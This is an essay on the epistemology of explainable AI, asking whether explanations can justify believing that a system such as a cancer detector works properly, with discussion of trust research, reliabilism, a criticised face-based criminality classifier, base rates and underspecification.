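# Can Explanations Justify the Belief That an AI System Works Properly?

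## Explanation, trust and justified belief

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems intelligible to people. The field exists because engineers do not write the rules that most of these systems follow. To build a neural network that sorts scans into healthy and diseased, for example, they run a training procedure that adjusts a very large number of internal values until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Afterwards, they often cannot say why the network gives the outputs it does. Hospitals, lenders and courts still use AI systems, so the people involved need some basis for believing that a system works properly. A system works properly if it does what it should in the setting where people use it, which can include being fair and safe as well as correct.

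An explanation seems an obvious basis for believing that an AI system works properly, but its value may depend on who receives it. In a footnote to *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) give the example of a newly developed system for detecting cancer. The engineer who built it understands it in detail, while his friend, an oncologist, has no insight into the system or any of its components. They suggest that the system might be trustworthy for the engineer but not for the oncologist, although the software and its error rate are the same for both.

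Suppose the oncologist will use the system on patients (the footnote doesn't specify this), and the engineer wants to put her in as good a position as his own. Both are stakeholders, the usual word in this literature for anyone who builds, uses or oversees an AI system, or is affected by its outputs.

### Kinds of explanation

When the system flags a scan as probably malignant, the engineer could show the oncologist which region of the image most influenced that output. Researchers call this a local explanation. He could instead give a global explanation, which describes how the system behaves as a whole, such as which features of a scan raise or lower its estimate across all patients, how it handles blurred images, and which tumours it tends to miss. A local explanation is directly relevant to whether the oncologist should accept today's output. It is much less useful for next week's patients,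 because the system may respond to other features in their scans.

Explanations also differ in where they come from. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, is an early and popular example. It uses only the model's inputs and outputs, not its internal workings. Given an image, LIME hides some patches, records how the model's output changes, repeats this many times with different patches, and fits a simple formula to the results. The patches with the largest weights in the formula become the explanation.

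The alternative is to derive the explanation from the system's internals. This takes minutes for a scoring rule with five items, because the rule is its own explanation. For large neural networks it is a research programme, mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to work out, by examining a network's internal parts, the algorithm it has learned. An engineer may know a network's architecture and training data thoroughly and still have little idea what the training produced, so the engineer in the example has to know more than how he built the system.

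### Trust and trustworthiness

Kästner and colleagues use "trust" to mean an attitude that a person has towards a system. That attitude is warranted if the system is trustworthy for that person, which roughly means that it works properly and the person would be justified in believing so. People can trust a system that isn't trustworthy, or fail to trust one that is. For example, a judge may put great trust in a system that assesses defendants even though it is racist. An elderly person who is suspicious of new technology may not trust a navigation system, despite knowing that it works very reliably and will get them to their destination safely.

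I think the navigation case is the more instructive of the two because the traveller already believes, with good reason, that the system works, but is still not ready to rely on it. Trusting a system and believing that it works properly are therefore different states, and evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other.

People's trust in a system can be affected by things unrelated to how well it works. Kästner and colleagues mention clever marketing, preconceptions, experience with similar systems and the attitudes of a person's social circle. A company that wants customers may be content with trust however it comes about, but a hospital should not be. Visser, Hammer and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, distinguish overtrust, where a person relies on a system when it would be wrong to, from disuse, where a person fails to rely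 on it when it would be right to. An oncologist who overtrusts the detector accepts its all-clear on a scan with a tumour in it, while disuse would mean dismissing a correct warning. Raising her trust in all cases makes disuse less likely but overtrust more likely, so it is worthwhile only if the system deserves that trust.

*The Importance of Distrust in AI* (Peters and Visser, 2023) notes that some authors define trustworthiness as the property of an AI that leads people to trust it, while others define it as the property that justifies their trust. Under the first definition, a faulty cancer detector would be trustworthy if advertising led people to trust it.

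### The explainability-trust hypothesis

Much of the early enthusiasm for explanations came from assuming that they make people trust AI systems more. Kästner and colleagues call this the explainability-trust hypothesis, and cite 68 works that connect explainability with trust. Some assert the connection without qualification, while others claim only that explanations help people reach an appropriate level of trust. The idea behind the hypothesis is plausible, since the oncologist has a reason to trust the system if she sees that it responded to the same part of the scan that worried her.

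The experiments available in 2021 did not support the general claim that explanations increase trust. Kästner and colleagues cite two studies in which they did. But Kizilcec found in 2016 that giving people too much information about an algorithm eroded their trust, and Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert found in 2019 that an explanation either made no difference or reduced trust. Telling people what an AI-based hiring tool would analyse could improve or worsen their view of it, for instance of its fairness. Schlicker and colleagues explained automated scheduling decisions to healthcare professionals and found no effect on how just they thought the decisions were.

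Some of these studies measure perceived fairness or justice rather than trust. Kästner and colleagues include them because these perceptions usually go along with trust, but a person can think a decision fair and still distrust the machine that made it. The review is also a short discussion of selected studies, without a pooled estimate. It is enough to refute the claim that explanations raise trust in general, but some explanations may still do so for some people under some conditions, as Kästner and colleagues acknowledge.

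They also offer three reasons why an explanation might fail to raise trust:

- The person's trust is already as high as it can go.
- The explanation reveals a problem with the system, so trust falls.
- The person cannot follow the explanation, or cannot use it to evaluate the system, so nothing changes.

Each of these possible reasons for the disappointing results has some support. Some people start out with very high trust in automation, developers use explanation methods to find bugs, and many of these methods produce output too technical for laypeople. It is less clear whether these reasons account for the results, and in 2021 Kästner and colleagues were still asking for research on the question.

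When an explanation reveals a problem with a system, a fall in trust is a success. If the region that mattered most turns out to be a hospital's stamp in the corner of the image, the oncologist ought to trust the detector less than she did before. Peters and Visser point out that Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated this use of LIME, with an explanation that exposed a wrong causal relation behind an automated decision, but their general remarks were mainly about getting people to trust. Such an explanation would count as a failure in an experiment that scores explanations by how much they increase trust.

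In 2023 Visser and colleagues still described the findings on explanations and trust as "mixed or inconclusive", but they cite the 2021 paper for this, so their assessment is not fully independent of it.

### What makes a belief justified

Even if someone showed that a certain kind of explanation reliably makes oncologists trust the detector, it would not follow that their trust was justified. Psychology studies what people believe and whether they feel justified in believing it, but not whether their beliefs are justified in the sense of being well founded. That question belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and belief, and epistemologists disagree about the answer.

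Internalists hold that justification depends only on what is internal to the believer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, some internalists take this to mean what the believer can access by reflection, while others include all of her mental states. On either view, two people who are alike in these internal respects are justified in believing the same things. For example, two oncologists might each read a convincing study of the detector's accuracy, one of which is a skilful fraud. If the fraud doesn't affect what goes on in their minds, an internalist has to say that they are equally justified in believing the detector is accurate.

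Reliabilists judge whether a belief is justified by how it was formed. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) observed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often produce false beliefs, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true ones. He proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The process need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts the required share of true beliefs well above half but otherwise leaves it vague.) The believer also need not be able to defend the belief. For Goldman, someone who has forgotten the compelling evidence they once had for a belief may still be justified in holding it.

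Goldman's condition concerns the reliability of the mental process by which a person forms a belief, which is easy to confuse with the reliability of the system the belief is about. If an oncologist believes on a hunch that a tumour detector works, the detector's record does not justify her belief, even if it is excellent.

The best-known case against reliabilism comes from the philosopher Laurence BonJour, who in 1980 imagined a man named Norman. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant, but he has no evidence that he has this power or that anyone could. He finds himself believing that the President is in New York City, and he is right. BonJour thought the belief plainly unjustified. Amia Srinivasan describes a case that supports reliabilism. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, comes home from a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist. She cannot point to anything he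 did, but he is racist, and she has registered subtle cues without being aware of them. Srinivasan thinks that Nour's belief is justified and that Nour knows her host is racist.

An oncologist who has worked beside the detector for a year could, like Nour, have a sense of its soundness that is based on something real but that she cannot put into words. A reliabilist could accept that sense as justification, while an internalist would want to know what reasons she has available. Kästner and colleagues state that they rely on an internalist notion of justification, so the reasons the oncologist herself can bring to mind matter a good deal.

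A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* adds that a defeater may also prevent a belief from becoming justified. In Goldman's example, Jones has accurate memories of being seven, but his parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, falsely tell him that he had amnesia at that age and later developed pseudo-memories. Jones keeps believing what he remembers. Although his memory is working well, his beliefs are not justified, because he is ignoring evidence that he ought to use. Goldman amended his theory so that, roughly, a reliable process is not enough to justify a belief if the believer had another reliable process available, such as weighing evidence he already had, that would have led him to give the belief up. Similarly, a credible report that the detector fails on images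 from a new scanner could undermine the oncologist's belief, even if the report later proved mistaken.

Having good grounds for a belief is different from believing on those grounds. Suppose the oncologist has read a sound study of the detector and remembers it well, but she believes the detector works because the salesman went to her old medical school. She would go on believing it even if the study were withdrawn. She has what philosophers call propositional justification, which is justification to believe something, but she lacks doxastic justification, which requires that she hold the belief justifiably (Silva and Oliveira, *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* (2002) defines the basing relation as the link between a belief and a reason for which the person holds it, and her belief has no such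 link to the study.

A person can also have grounds for a belief without holding it. Goldman gives the example of an undecided person who asks for advice and is told that she is "justified" in believing something, meaning that she would be justified if she came to believe it. He calls this ex ante justification. On his analysis, she has it if there is a reliable way for her to form the belief from her present state of mind. Kästner and colleagues' notion of trustworthiness is conditional in the same way, so a system can be trustworthy for an oncologist who has not made up her mind about it.

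### Understanding

People hope that explanations will give them understanding, which is more than having true beliefs. A person can know that it is raining but know very little about why it is raining or when it will stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes understanding as concerned with how things depend on one another. Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, asks what a person gains in moving from knowing that an eclipse occurred to understanding why it did. One answer, at least as old as Aristotle, is knowledge of the cause. For Robert Nozick, understanding a thing also means seeing how it would connect with things that did not happen.

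The oncologist could memorise the number of layers in the network, the number of scans in its training set and the fact that it gives weight to irregular margins, and still understand almost nothing about it. Even if the engineer gave her a correct explanation, she would also have to grasp it. Strevens (2024) insists on this requirement in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, and he takes grasping a property to be the ability to recognise instances of it. If the explanation mentions irregular margins, she grasps that part of it to the extent that she can pick them out on a scan.

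Other people can test an ability, which matters because the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone understands. The philosopher Henk de Regt argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and conspiracy theories give some audiences a strong sense of understanding while explaining nothing. To test understanding of the cancer detector, we could take a scan that neither the engineer nor the oncologist has seen the system process, alter it (for example, by blurring the margin of a lesion or pasting in a stamp from another hospital), and ask each of them what the system will output and why before running it. Asking why matters because someone who has watched the system for a year may predict well out of habit. If the engineer understands the system as the example supposes, he should do well on both questions, while the oncologist should do badly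 if she has only her memorised facts, however clear the explanation seemed to her.

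## The argument that understanding justifies belief

Suppose the engineer explains the detector so well that the oncologist matches his performance on the altered scans. She can say what the system will output and why. Kästner and colleagues argue that this kind of understanding can help justify a belief about how well a system works. If they are right, an explanation can be valuable to her even if it doesn't change how much she trusts the detector.

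### Two conditions for trustworthiness

Their argument starts from a definition. A system is trustworthy to a stakeholder in a context if and only if:

- (a) the system works properly in that context, and
- (b) the stakeholder "would be justified" in believing (a) if they came to believe it.

A detector that misses most tumours fails (a), even if the evidence for it looks good. An oncologist who has read convincing but fraudulent evidence may be justified in believing that such a detector works, but it is still not trustworthy to her. A detector that works very well fails (b) if there is no evidence that it works.

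Taken literally, (b) is too easy to meet. Imagine an oncologist so careful that she would never believe that a detector works before reading a good trial of it, and suppose she has not read one. If she came to believe that the detector works, she would have read a trial by then, so her belief would be justified. The detector therefore seems to meet (b) for her already, although she has no evidence. It makes more sense to read (b) as requiring that the reasons she has now would justify the belief. That reading also fits Goldman's idea of ex ante justification, which starts from the person's present state of mind.

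Kästner and colleagues are internalists about justification, so they hold that a low error rate is not one of the oncologist's reasons for belief until she learns about it. The designers have little control over whether her colleagues dislike AI, but they can decide what evidence to supply with the system, and an explanation is one kind of evidence.

### The argument in steps

Kästner and colleagues give their reasoning in two sentences. In numbered steps, it is roughly this:

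1. Accurate explanations can give a stakeholder a sufficient understanding of a system.
2. A sufficient understanding of a system can justify the stakeholder's belief about how well it works.
3. So accurate explanations can justify the stakeholder's belief about how well the system works.

The argument is presented as theoretical rather than empirical, because whether a belief would be justified is a question for epistemology. The disappointing experiments on explanations and trust therefore do not refute it, since measuring how much oncologists trust a detector, for example, does not establish how much they should trust it.

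Still, much of the argument is empirical. The altered scans would help to settle whether a given explanation gives a particular oncologist understanding, and the explanation's accuracy depends on how the detector actually works. Epistemology can supply only the principle in step 2, that someone who understands a system well enough has good reason for a belief about its performance. That principle is purely theoretical only for an internalist. A reliabilist would need a study to find out whether people who form beliefs about AI systems from explanations mostly end up with true ones.

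The word "sufficient" is also ambiguous. If it means "sufficient to justify the belief", step 2 is true by definition, and the argument depends on whether explanations can provide that much understanding. Step 2 could be false if "sufficient" means something weaker, such as enough to predict the system's outputs. For example, the oncologist might be able to predict perfectly that the detector will flag any scan with a certain hospital's stamp on it, but that wouldn't justify believing that the detector works properly.

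There is some reason to doubt that explanations can provide much understanding. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between completeness and understandability. A full specification of the model and its training data might completely explain a decision, but nobody could understand it. An explanation that a person can follow has to leave things out, so it is only approximately correct. The engineer chooses what to leave out, so the oncologist has to hope that nothing important is missing.

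### The missing premise

Kästner and colleagues say only that understanding will "often be helpful". They do not claim that it is necessary or sufficient for a justified belief, and either claim would be false.

Paracetamol is a counterexample to the claim that understanding is necessary for justified belief. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) point out in *Justifiability and AI* that doctors and patients have trusted it for decades, although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. They trust such drugs because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them. Their point is about trust, but the same seems true of justification. A doctor who knows the trial results has excellent grounds for believing that paracetamol works.

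To show that understanding is not enough for trust, they imagine a simple, transparent algorithm for managing a queue for donated organs. It weighs all the right factors, except that driving a red sports car reduces a patient's chance of a fair allocation by a tenth. Someone who understood this algorithm would rightly trust it less. Kästner and colleagues allow for such cases, which mean that step 3 supports less than it may seem to. An accurate explanation can justify a belief about how well a system works, including the belief that it works badly.

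To get from understanding to the belief that a system works properly, a person needs another premise, namely that working in this way leads to proper results in this context. With that premise added, the argument for the oncologist looks like this:

1. The engineer's explanation justifies her in believing that the detector works in a certain way, for example by responding to irregular margins.
2. She is justified in believing that a detector which works in that way gives proper results for her patients.
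3. So she is justified in believing that the detector gives proper results for her patients.

Even if the added premise is true, she needs grounds for believing it, and an account of the network's internals does not contain them. Those grounds might come from tests or from medical knowledge about which tumours have irregular margins. The engineer may be worse placed than she is to judge the premise, because he could know exactly what the detector responds to without knowing whether it is a reliable sign of cancer. He therefore needs some knowledge of oncology, as well as a detailed understanding of the detector, before he has reason to trust it.

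Mattioli and colleagues quote a condition from earlier work that comes close to the missing premise. According to that work, explanations could lead to trustworthy AI if the user understands the model's true reasoning and that reasoning matches the user's prior idea of agreeable reasoning. But that prior idea may be wrong.

### A classifier of "criminal" faces

An infamous study shows how much the argument depends on its missing premise. In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, Wu and Zhang (2016) reprint an earlier paper of theirs and reply to objections to it. In the earlier paper, they trained classifiers to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, using 1,856 ID photos of Chinese men aged 18 to 55 without facial hair or scars. The 730 photos of criminals came from police sources, and the 1,126 photos of non-criminals came from the internet.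 Their best classifier, a neural network of a kind common in image recognition, correctly labelled 89.51% of the photos held back from training.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) mistakenly says that the network in this case was right about 95% of the time. He takes the figure from another measure that Wu and Zhang report, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which was 0.9540. AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen criminal than to a randomly chosen non-criminal. Accuracy is the share of photos it labels correctly once someone has decided how high a score counts as "criminal". The network's accuracy was 89.51%, which means about 195 wrong labels in 1,856, whereas 95.4% would mean about 85. A program that always answered "non-criminal" would have an accuracy of 61% on these photos and an AUC of 0.5.

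Durán's philosophical point still holds after the correction. He argues that Wu and Zhang confuse a technically correct output with a justified belief in that output. Ptolemy's model of the heavens also made accurate predictions, but it was fundamentally wrong about how planets move. On Durán's view, Wu and Zhang are not justified in believing that someone is a criminal from facial traits alone, however accurately their network sorts photos.

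"However accurately" seems too strong. If the network had been right about nine in ten strangers, all photographed in the same way, that would be some reason to take its next output seriously. But the tests did not show this. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) point out in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* that the photos of criminals all came from the police and the other photos all came from the web. Any consistent difference between the two sources would let the network get the right answer without learning anything about criminals. The photos held back for testing had the same flaw, so good results on them are no reassurance.

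As a precaution, Wu and Zhang gave the photos random labels and retrained the classifiers, and average accuracy fell to 48%. This is good evidence that the network had not just memorised its training photos. But random labels also break the link between label and source, so the test could not show whether the network had relied on the source. Because the network might also have picked up traces of particular cameras, they added visible noise to the photos. Classifiers that used only the positions of points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth were still right 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 79% to 84% before. Camera traces are therefore unlikely to explain all of this accuracy. But a difference in facial expression would survive the noise, because it moves the corners of the mouth.

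Durán then argues that transparency, by which he means showing how an algorithm's inner workings lead to its output, would not have helped. He thinks that Wu and Zhang would be reasoning in a circle if they used the network's own functions to justify trusting its output, and he prefers an account on which justification comes from evidence of reliability outside the algorithm. But his example of this circular reasoning is their appeal to the AUC, a test score that anyone can calculate from the outputs and the correct labels without looking inside the network.

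Wu and Zhang's account of which facial features distinguish the two groups is a better test of what explanations can do. They found three such features. According to the averages in their table, the curvature of the upper lip was 19.6% greater in criminals, the angle from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth was 23.4% smaller, and the inner corners of the eyes were 5.6% closer together. (Their text swaps the first two percentages.) They found these features by running a separate method on the photos, so it isn't certain that the network used them. Suppose it did, and that this explanation is accurate.

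Cesare Lombroso, a nineteenth-century Italian doctor, thought that criminals were born with distinctive faces, so he might have found this explanation reassuring. *Criminal machine learning*, a case study from the university course Calling Bullshit, draws the opposite conclusion from the same features. When a person smiles, the corners of the mouth spread and the upper lip straightens. People tend to look pleasant in photos for company websites, while the police don't choose photos to flatter anyone. The network may therefore have learned to detect a faint smile.

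In their reply, Wu and Zhang say that they did control for smiling, though not for subtler differences, such as whether a face looks relaxed or strained. Their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the composite faces of non-criminals, only somewhat more relaxed expressions. That may be right, but it doesn't justify trusting the classifier, since looking relaxed in a photo is not a sign of obeying the law either.

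Lombroso and the critics could agree on the explanation and still disagree about whether the network works properly, because they have different beliefs about what the features indicate. The reasoning would match Lombroso's idea of agreeable reasoning, so his case would meet the condition that Mattioli and colleagues quote, but meeting it would not justify his belief. Durán himself notes that a defender of explanations could make a similar point, that an explanation might show that the algorithm had ignored the scientifically relevant aspects of the pictures. The face classifier is therefore a poor argument against explanations in general. The list of features was useful to the critics only because they also knew how smiling changes a face and where the photos came from.

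### What "works properly" means

Kästner and colleagues deliberately leave "works properly" vague. They say only that meeting every specified requirement may not be enough, since a hiring system has to be fair even if nobody listed fairness as a requirement. Vagueness is reasonable in a general definition, but the oncologist cannot check whether responding to irregular margins leads to proper results until she has made several decisions about which results are proper.

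A belief about one output, such as "the detector is right about this scan", is different from a belief about the whole system, such as "the detector is usually right", and either can be true without the other.

A detector that finds 97% of tumours may still miss every tumour of a rare type that makes up 2% of cases. An oncologist who wants to use the detector to rule out cancer should therefore care about its worst-case performance at least as much as its average performance.

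**Which context.** Wu and Zhang give a striking example when they object to journalists' reports about their classifier. They assume that it flags 89% of criminals and 7% of non-criminals, and that 0.36% of people are criminals, which is their figure for the crime rate in China. The probability that a flagged man is a criminal is then

0.89 × 0.0036 / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) ≈ 0.044,

or about 4.4%. In their own collection of photos, where 39% of the men are criminals, the same two rates would make about 89% of the flags correct. The network is the same in both cases, and only the people in front of it have changed. The same thing happens with cancer. Suppose a detector flags 90% of scans with a tumour and 10% of scans without one. In a clinic where half the patients have cancer, nine flags in ten are right. In a screening programme where one person in 200 has cancer, only about one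 in 23 is. So the oncologist could be justified in believing that a flag means cancer in the clinic, and quite unjustified in believing it in the screening programme.

Testing a classifier requires a standard for what counts as a right answer. Bowyer and colleagues imagine five photos of one man, taken before he thinks of committing a crime, after he decides to commit one, after he has done it, while he is in prison, and after his release. If the correct label changes from "not criminal" to "criminal" or back between two photos, something about his face must have changed too. If it never changes, he must have been born a criminal. They find none of these options credible, so the classifier has no right answer to give. Wu and Zhang later accepted that treating court convictions as the truth had been "a serious oversight". A cancer detector is easier to test because a biopsy can usually settle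 whether a tumour is malignant. But if the engineer tested his detector against radiologists' opinions, he knows only how often it agrees with them.

The oncologist might then believe that, among patients referred to her clinic and scanned on its present machines, the detector misses at most 5% of the cancers that a biopsy would confirm, and at most 10% in any age group. The numbers are invented, but evidence can support or undermine a belief of this form. It also makes clear what she would have to recheck if the clinic bought a new scanner.

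Other people need different beliefs about the system. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, distinguishes five roles people can have in relation to an algorithm: developing it, using it to make decisions, deciding to adopt it, being subject to its decisions, and regulating it. A hospital manager deciding whether to buy the detector needs a belief about thousands of future scans, while a patient mostly needs one about her own, so an explanation that is enough for the patient could be nearly useless to the manager.

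### From one output to the whole system

Kästner and colleagues' argument is about how well a system works, but a local explanation concerns only a single output.

One reason is that LIME's simple formula describes the model only around one case. As Babic and colleagues put it, a straight line can touch a curve at one point but cannot follow it everywhere. Suppose that part of the detector's score is the square of how far a lesion's density is from normal, so both unusually dense and unusually light lesions raise the score. For a lesion three units denser than normal, a small increase in density raises the score at a rate of six points per unit. For a lesion three units lighter than normal, the same increase lowers the score at the same rate. The oncologist would learn from one patient's explanation that higher density counts towards cancer, and from the other's that it counts against. Both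 explanations are accurate, but neither shows that the score rises as density moves away from normal in either direction.

SHAP, another popular method, has the same limitation. It divides the credit for an output among the inputs, as game theorists divide the gains from cooperation among players. Babic and colleagues illustrate this with a shared taxi that costs $20. If Alice books first, the cost is $10 and Bob adds $10. If Bob books first, the cost is $15 and Alice adds $5. Averaged over the two orders, Alice's share is $7.50 and Bob's is $12.50. These shares are correct for that ride, but they are little help in working out what Alice should pay on another journey with someone else.

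The other reason is that one case is a very small sample, so the oncologist can do better by looking at many explanations. If she checks 300 randomly chosen scans and finds that the detector responded to a sensible region in every one, she can be about 95% confident that it responds to a silly region in fewer than 1% of similar scans. This is evidence about the system, but it doesn't cover scans unlike the ones she sampled. It also doesn't show what the detector does with the region, and a network that responds to the right part of the image can still classify it incorrectly.

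Unfavourable evidence counts for more than favourable evidence here. If the oncologist believes that the detector responds only to tissue, a single scan on which it responded to a stamp refutes this belief, while one on which it responded to a tumour barely supports it.

### Understanding why a decision is correct

Babic and colleagues think people who ask how an AI system reached its decision are usually asking for the wrong thing. They distinguish between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. For example, John suspects he has a blood-borne disease, and he donates blood because he knows the donation service will test it. This motivating reason explains his donation but doesn't justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

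Babic and colleagues argue that methods like LIME and SHAP are supposed to reveal something like the AI's motivating reasons but fail to do so, and that the people affected by a decision need normative reasons anyway. They compare this to an appeal court, where the judge asks whether the reasons given in the original judgment are sound, not what was going on in the first judge's mind. They call the property they want justifiability, and conclude that people can trust a system that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can readily understand it.

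Babic and colleagues' main example is a queue of 100 people waiting for a kidney. The first 50 places go to white patients in their fifties in poor health, and the last 50 to Black patients in their twenties in good health. Tom, a Black patient in 57th place, wants to know why he is there. A list of the inputs that most affected his score would not tell him whether his place was fair. He needs an argument about how much weight the queue should give to need, the chance of a successful transplant and the years of life gained, and whether race may play any part. They think people should make this argument, and are sceptical of leaving it to a machine.

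A similar point applies to the cancer detector. A cancer diagnosis is correct if the patient has cancer, and it is no less correct if the detector reached it by noticing a faint texture that correlates with malignancy. The oncologist may learn more from being told that the lesion has grown since last year. A reader who expected every good decision to have a cause that looks sensible would reject many correct ones.

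A defender of Kästner and colleagues' argument can reply in several ways. One reply is that reasons for a single decision serve a different purpose from a belief about the system. If the oncologist can see that a scan shows cancer, she hardly needs the detector. She needs to know how well it works on scans she cannot judge, where she has no independent reasons to check its output against.

Reasons given afterwards for an output, even respectable ones, are also weak evidence that the output is right, because they are too easy to produce. A capable radiologist can find something suspicious to say about many harmless shadows. Babic and colleagues accept that people can produce false justifications, but they think that having to state a reason at least exposes it to criticism.

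Their own examples also suggest that it matters how a decision was made. They concede that an appeal judge should take notice if the first judge accepted a bribe. The red sports car algorithm is untrustworthy because of a rule inside it. The patients who lost out might each receive a plausible justification for their place in the queue and never find out about the rule.

The most important answer is that Babic and colleagues ask for a system to be reliable as well as justifiable. The oncologist wants to know in large part whether her system is reliable, and she cannot learn that from moral argument. They are right that no description of an algorithm settles what it ought to do, which is why Tom's case is so hard to resolve by looking inside the system. The standard is much less disputed in the oncologist's case, since everyone agrees that a cancer detector should find cancer. She lacks good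 reason to believe that this one does, and if detectors are like paracetamol, a trial could give her that reason without any explanation.

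## Deciding whether test results are enough

Suppose a hospital runs that trial on scans from thousands of patients, and the detector flags 950 of the 1,000 patients whose biopsies show cancer. The oncologist reads the report and finds nothing wrong with it. She may still be curious about how the detector works, but if the trial already justifies her belief that it works properly, she doesn't need the engineer's explanation to justify it.

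### The precedent from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that insisting on explanations from medical AI at the expense of accuracy would be a mistake, because the rest of medicine doesn't meet that standard. Paracetamol is one example. Doctors also prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder, although its mechanism remains uncertain.

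London also thinks that medical explanations are often unreliable because knowledge of the causes of disease is so incomplete. In the 1980s, for example, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs such as flecainide to suppress extra heartbeats, since patients with many extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. A randomised trial then found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. The drugs did suppress the extra heartbeats, but the doctors were wrong to infer that this would keep patients alive.

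But a test of an AI system may be less informative than a drug trial. Drug trials often measure how patients fare, but a test of accuracy measures only how often the detector agrees with the biopsy. Finding more tumours won't lengthen anyone's life if the extra tumours were harmless. A paracetamol tablet made next year will also contain the same molecule as the tablets in the trial, whereas the engineer may retrain his detector next month, and the clinic may buy a scanner that produces different images.

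### Computational reliabilism

Durán has worked out in some detail how evidence other than an explanation could justify relying on an algorithm, a view he calls computational reliabilism. He developed it with Nico Formanek in 2018 for computer simulations and applied it to medical AI with Karin Jongsma in 2021. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* lists the four criteria that Durán and Jongsma used: verification and validation methods, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. Verification means checking that a program computes what its designers intended, and validation means comparing its outputs with the world. Robustness analysis tests whether the results hold when the inputs or assumptions change.

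In the 2025 version, Durán defines a justified belief in an output as follows. A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm produces true outputs most of the time, where "true" means roughly good enough for the purpose at hand, and its makers must have specified, coded and maintained it with the help of various reliability indicators. These are methods, practices and knowledge that give people reason to think the algorithm reliable. He sorts them into three types:

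- Technical performance covers error rates, tolerance of new kinds of data, and how the makers collected and handled their data. Durán's cautionary example is Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software bugs led to radiation overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, the error messages were cryptic, and there was no backup safety mechanism.
- Computer-based scientific practice concerns how well the algorithm fits the science of its field, and the expertise that went into it. Wu and Zhang's face classifier had an impressive score, but it does badly here, because they did not connect it to any serious account of what crime is.
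- The social construction of reliability is the scrutiny of an algorithm by people other than its makers, who may debate it, test it themselves and try to replicate its results.

Durán compares these indicators to what makes a microscope credible. Its makers use the laws of optics to build and calibrate it, the researchers who use it have relevant background knowledge, and a scientific community is competent to accept or reject what they report. None of this requires a biologist to take the microscope apart.

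Durán understands an algorithm's reliability as a propensity, meaning what it would usually do over an appropriate range of cases, including cases it hasn't processed. A good track record is therefore only evidence of reliability. This seems right, since a detector that has processed only ten easy scans may have a perfect record and still be unreliable.

The definition has awkward consequences, though. In the screening programme where one person in 200 has cancer, a program that always answers "no cancer" is right 99.5% of the time. Durán can deny that it is reliable in his sense, because no medical knowledge went into it. But then reliability depends mostly on the indicators, and he leaves their order and weight open, although he accepts that they come in degrees, vary in relevance with the context and may conflict. The oncologist gets a useful list of things to look into, but no way of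 deciding what to conclude if, say, the error rates are excellent and nobody outside the company has replicated them.

A more serious problem is that the definition hardly mentions the person who holds the belief. Taken literally, it implies that an oncologist who has never heard of the trial and believes the detector on a hunch is justified whenever the detector is reliable. Goldman's theory doesn't imply this, because a hunch is not a reliable way to form a belief. The definition would be more plausible if it required the oncologist to believe the output because of the indicators.

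### Why a good score may not carry over

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that a track record alone cannot justify believing that a deep-learning model (a neural network with many layers) is reliable. He thinks scientists can be justified in relying on such models, but on other grounds. He points out that the record of deep learning as a whole is of little use, partly because nobody has counted the failed attempts to train a good model. The relevant record is a particular model's performance on data it did not see in training. Duede has two main objections to relying on that performance. The more important one is underspecification, where many models score equally well in testing but behave differently in use.

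Suppose the engineer trains his detector twice, using the same program and the same scans but a different random seed, the number that determines the network's arbitrary starting values. At the hospital that supplied the scans, tumours nearly always show both irregular margins and a grainy texture, and the grain comes partly from the hospital's scanner. Either sign is enough to sort almost all the scans, so nothing in the training favours one over the other. By chance, network A comes to depend on the margins and network B on the texture. The engineer tests both on scans he held back from the same hospital, and both are right 95% of the time. Then a clinic installs the detector alongside a scanner that smooths the grain away. Network A is still right 95% of the time, but network B is right only 70% of the time. The engineer could not have predicted this difference from his test scores, because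 they were the same for both networks.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour and colleagues, 2020) showed that real networks behave like this. In one experiment, the researchers trained networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photos of the retina. The networks differed only in their random seed and performed almost identically on ordinary test photos, but their performance varied much more on photos from a type of camera missing from the training data. In another experiment, networks that classified skin conditions differed more in their accuracy on particular skin types than in their overall accuracy. The researchers found similar problems in language processing, predictions from health records and genetics.

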